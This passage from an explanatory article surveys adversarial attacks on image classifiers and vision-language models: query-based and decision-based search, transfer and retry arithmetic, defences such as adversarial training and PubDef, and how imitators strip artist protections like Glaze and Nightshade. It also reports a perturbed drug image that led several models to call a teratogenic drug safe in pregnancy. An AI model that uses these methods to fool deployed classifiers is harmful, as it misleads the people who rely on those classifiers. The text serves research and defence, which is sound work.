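where $h$ is a small step. Estimating the whole gradient this way, one input value at a time, would take 301,056 queries for a photograph with 150,528 values. Practical attacks need far fewer because they don't need the whole gradient. Square Attack, a standard method, changes the image in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the scores move in the right direction.

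In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the top label. To alter a photograph of a dog so that the model labels it "cat", the attacker can start with a picture that the model labels "cat" and blend it with the dog photograph. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval in which the label changes, and after ten queries has located the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker then tests small changes around that point to learn which way the boundary runs, and moves along it towards the original photograph. The attacker learns less from each label than from a list of probabilities, so hiding the probabilities generally raises the number of queries needed.

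Sitawarin and colleagues used Square Attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, reducing its accuracy from 96.3% to 36.6% after 100 queries per image and to 0.2% after 1,000. At a tenth of a cent per query, 1,000 queries would cost a dollar. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) found a similar weakness in an ordinary ResNet-18, whose accuracy fell from 95% to 26% after 500 queries with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

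A service can make an attack harder by limiting how many queries each user may send and by watching for long runs of nearly identical images. It can also add random noise to each input, which hides the small changes in score that guide the attacker's search. When Sitawarin and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of about 5 on the 255-step pixel scale, their ordinary classifier kept 66.2% accuracy after 1,000 attack queries, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 89.2%. An attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, but reducing the noise to a tenth takes about 100 repeats.

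### The arithmetic of retries

The claim that transfer is rare is plainly false for some targets. Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods to make 264 transfer attacks. The most effective of these reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But suppose that a defence works and only 5% of attempts succeed. If an attacker tries $n$ variants whose outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

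$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 64% for 20 variants and 95% for 60. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about a defence that stops 95% of attempts. They add that an attacker can often test variants through the model's programming interface or a private social-media account, then publish only one that works.

Real attempts on the same picture are not independent, because some pictures are much easier to attack than others. Three hypothetical targets show how much this matters. Attacks on each target succeed 5% of the time on average, but the successes are spread over a different share of the pictures.

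| Chance of success with one variant | 1 variant | 20 variants | 60 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every picture | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% for half the pictures, 0% for the rest | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| 100% for one picture in twenty, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last case, retrying is useless unless the attacker can change the picture. Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 photographs came close to this pattern, since most altered inputs fooled nearly all the target models or nearly none. Asking the same model the same question again may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that it resembled a pregnancy supplement, then asked six models five times each whether it was safe to take during pregnancy. Five models answered yes every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug.

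Different attack methods can also fail in the same cases. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against only four of their 264 attacks. It kept 90.3% accuracy under the strongest of those four and 88.6% under the strongest of all 264, so an attacker who tried the other 260 would have gained less than two percentage points.

Retries help most when the attacker can vary the photograph, the goal picture, the question and the surrogates. In Mamede and colleagues' work on deepfake detectors, a varied collection of perturbations fooled a detector on far more images than a single attack usually did. A seller can photograph a product from many angles, but someone who wants a model to misread one famous news photograph has fewer options. Retries help little if the first failure exposes the attacker, as it might at an airport gate.

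### Adversarial training

Adversarial training addresses both direct and transferred attacks. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, as of April 2026, the best classifier labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under the strongest known attack with a budget of 8. On the same two measures, an ordinary classifier scored 94.78% and 0.0%, and the method Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scored 87.14% and 44.04%. Results have improved since then, but the best model still fails on more than a quarter of the images when the attacker has its weights. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the best RobustBench result is 42.66% under attack and 75.22% without one.

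These scores can also fall when someone designs an attack for a particular defence. One CIFAR-10 entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% in the standard test, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to its unusual design lowered the score to 73.10%.

Hardening usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 of RobustBench's hardened models with ordinary classifiers of the same architecture. For about half the models, none of them on ImageNet, Bunzel had to use a related architecture instead. The average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points in the easiest setting to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a budget of only 4, the average hardened model had 73.1% accuracy without an attack, 8.5 points lower than its ordinary counterpart, and 46.7% under attack.

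A company may reject such a loss if attacks are rare. The scores also apply only to changes within the stated budget, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles recoloured photographs or stickers.

### Training only against transferred attacks

Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on other models to the target model's training data. The target learns to resist these attacks as well as those computed from its own weights as they change during training. PubDef develops this idea to defend against attacks computed on public models.

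Sitawarin and colleagues treat the choice of models as a game in which the attacker picks a public model to attack and the defender picks a classifier to deploy. When the defender had four classifiers, each trained against one public model, the best random mixture of them had an expected accuracy of 73.0%. A single classifier trained against all four public models had 90.4% to 96.3% accuracy, depending on the attack's source.

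For the full defence on CIFAR-10, the defender trained against one public model from each of four groups: ordinary models, models trained to resist blur and similar damage, and two groups of models hardened under different limits on the perturbation. The choice of models matters much more than the number. Adding more models from these groups raised accuracy under attack by only about one point, while leaving out the damage-resistant model lowered it by 31.7 points.

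The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered images | Strongest of 264 transferred attacks | Square Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial | 85.3 | 68.8 | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 55.2 | 8.8 |

PubDef was much better than adversarial training at stopping transferred attacks, and almost as accurate as an ordinary classifier on unaltered images. On ImageNet, it kept 63.0% accuracy under the strongest transferred attack, compared with 36.2% for the adversarially trained classifier. But its advantage disappeared when the attacker could send queries, and an attacker who had its weights reduced its accuracy to 0%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier in the table keeps 58.0% accuracy under direct attack, according to RobustBench.

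Adding random noise to the inputs offset much of PubDef's weakness. With the same amount of noise as before, it kept 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries and 88.9% on unaltered images. Sitawarin and colleagues present PubDef as one layer of protection for services that also keep their weights secret and control queries. They left the strongest ensemble attacks of the time to future work, so the 88.6% may overstate its accuracy against newer attacks. Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic and say that defences against transfer have so far proved fruitless.

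### Harder to reach, easier to fool

A change that stops transfer can even make a model weaker against direct attack. Zimmer and Karame changed only the learning rate. They tested each network with a transferred attack, computed on ten surrogates at once, and with 500 queries of Square Attack, both at a budget of 8. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for this experiment and several other defences they tested.

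| Target | Unaltered images | Transferred attack | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, usual learning rate | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network, learning rate 1,000 times lower | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Seven networks trained on the same data | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Seven networks trained on separate parts of the data | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| JPEG compression of inputs | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

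Zimmer and Karame explain the effect of the learning rate by the curvature of the loss around an image. A lower rate produces a more sharply curved loss, whose gradients align less well with those of typical surrogates. But curvature also helps someone who attacks the model directly. If the loss has to rise by $c$ before the label changes, the smallest successful perturbation has a length of at least

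$$\frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

where $g$ is the target's loss gradient and σ its curvature. With $c = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 1, this minimum is 0.08 when σ is 1 but only 0.02 when σ is 4. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, so the real perturbation may be larger, but the guarantee shrinks as curvature grows.

On ImageNet, the lower learning rates did more harm than good. Dividing the usual rate by 100 raised accuracy under the transferred attack from 11% to 20%, but cut accuracy on unaltered images from 69% to 47%.

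### Several models and hidden preprocessing

Using several models helps only if they fail on different inputs. In Zimmer and Karame's test, seven networks trained on the same data resisted transferred attacks no better than one. Training each network on a separate seventh of the data raised accuracy under the transferred attack to 63%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by nine points. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the 63% to 17%. The ten surrogates were trained in the usual way, so these figures don't cover an attacker who copies the defender's method.

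Two earlier methods, DVERGE and TRS, train several networks together to have different weaknesses. Sitawarin and colleagues combined each with adversarial training and measured accuracy under the strongest transferred attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 59.6% with DVERGE and 66.7% with TRS, while a single hardened network reached 68.8%. On CIFAR-100, TRS did better than the single network, with 39.1% compared with 32.8%.

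A company can also blur, compress or resize images without disclosing how. This can work well against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it, as a slight blur did against one attack on GPT-5.4. An attacker who suspects such a step can compute the perturbation under many random blurs, crops and compressions, so that it survives most of them. An attacker who can query the target doesn't need to identify the hidden step, because the target's answers already reflect its effect. Secrecy makes attacks harder, but a fixed step gives little protection once an attacker can test images freely.

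### When artists need transfer

Limited transfer can also hurt people who use adversarial perturbations to protect themselves. Someone can fine-tune an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures so that it produces new ones in the same style. To guard against this, artists can use tools such as Glaze and Mist to add a perturbation to each artwork before posting it. The generator uses an encoder to compress each picture into a representation, and the perturbation shifts this representation towards a different style. Another tool, Anti-DreamBooth, disrupts the part of the generator that removes noise.

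Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that the artist is at a permanent disadvantage because the perturbation has to be chosen before publishing. An imitator can later try any generator, training program and way of cleaning the picture, and needs only one combination that defeats the protection. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool of the same name, also describes protection against future methods as an inherent challenge.

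Hönig and colleagues tested the three tools on 18 pictures by each of ten artists. They asked people to compare imitations made from protected pictures with imitations made from unprotected ones. If the protection had no effect, people would prefer each kind half the time.

The researchers first used a standard training program without trying to remove the protection. People preferred the imitation from Glaze-protected pictures 30% of the time, although Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%. The program differed from the one used in Glaze's evaluation mainly in its software library, model and settings. This is an ordinary failure of transfer, because the perturbation lost much of its effect when the training setup changed.

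The most effective countermeasure instead removed the perturbation by adding random noise to each protected picture, then using a public model to enlarge and clean it. The median preference for the resulting imitations was above 40% for all three tools. When people could choose the best result from four countermeasures, they preferred it to the imitation from unprotected pictures more than half the time. Having four attempts against one favours the imitator, but a real imitator would have the same advantage.

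Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to resist these methods. Pictures already online kept their old protection, and *GLEAN* (2024) soon reported promising results from a model trained to remove the new protection. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) attacked Nightshade, a related tool that alters pictures so that they damage generators trained on them. LightShed detected protected images with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection, according to the University of Cambridge. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that an imitator can remove many kinds of protection without a specialised tool, by asking a general image-editing model to clean up the picture.

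Transfer has improved. *VOID* (2026) describes perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that also disrupted other versions of Stable Diffusion and two newer FLUX models with a different architecture, while earlier protections lost much of their effect on unfamiliar models. These results rely on automated scores, which Hönig and colleagues consider unreliable for judging style. Better transfer alone also doesn't stop an imitator from removing the perturbation first.

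Protection also varies from picture to picture. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, tested six methods on 300 artworks and found that pictures hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. They limited how visible the changes could be on average, and counted a picture as protected if about half of the imitations lost its style or were too distorted to use. By one measure of style, applying the same method at the same strength to every picture left 17.8% of them unprotected, including 48.4% of the hardest quarter.

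Kang and colleagues then built a tool that predicts how well each method will protect a given picture and chooses the weakest one that should be enough. This reduced the unprotected share to 3.8%. But if the imitator first cleans the pictures with a strong method, few artworks pass the test whichever protection the artist chooses, and the tool can only warn the artist before the picture goes online.
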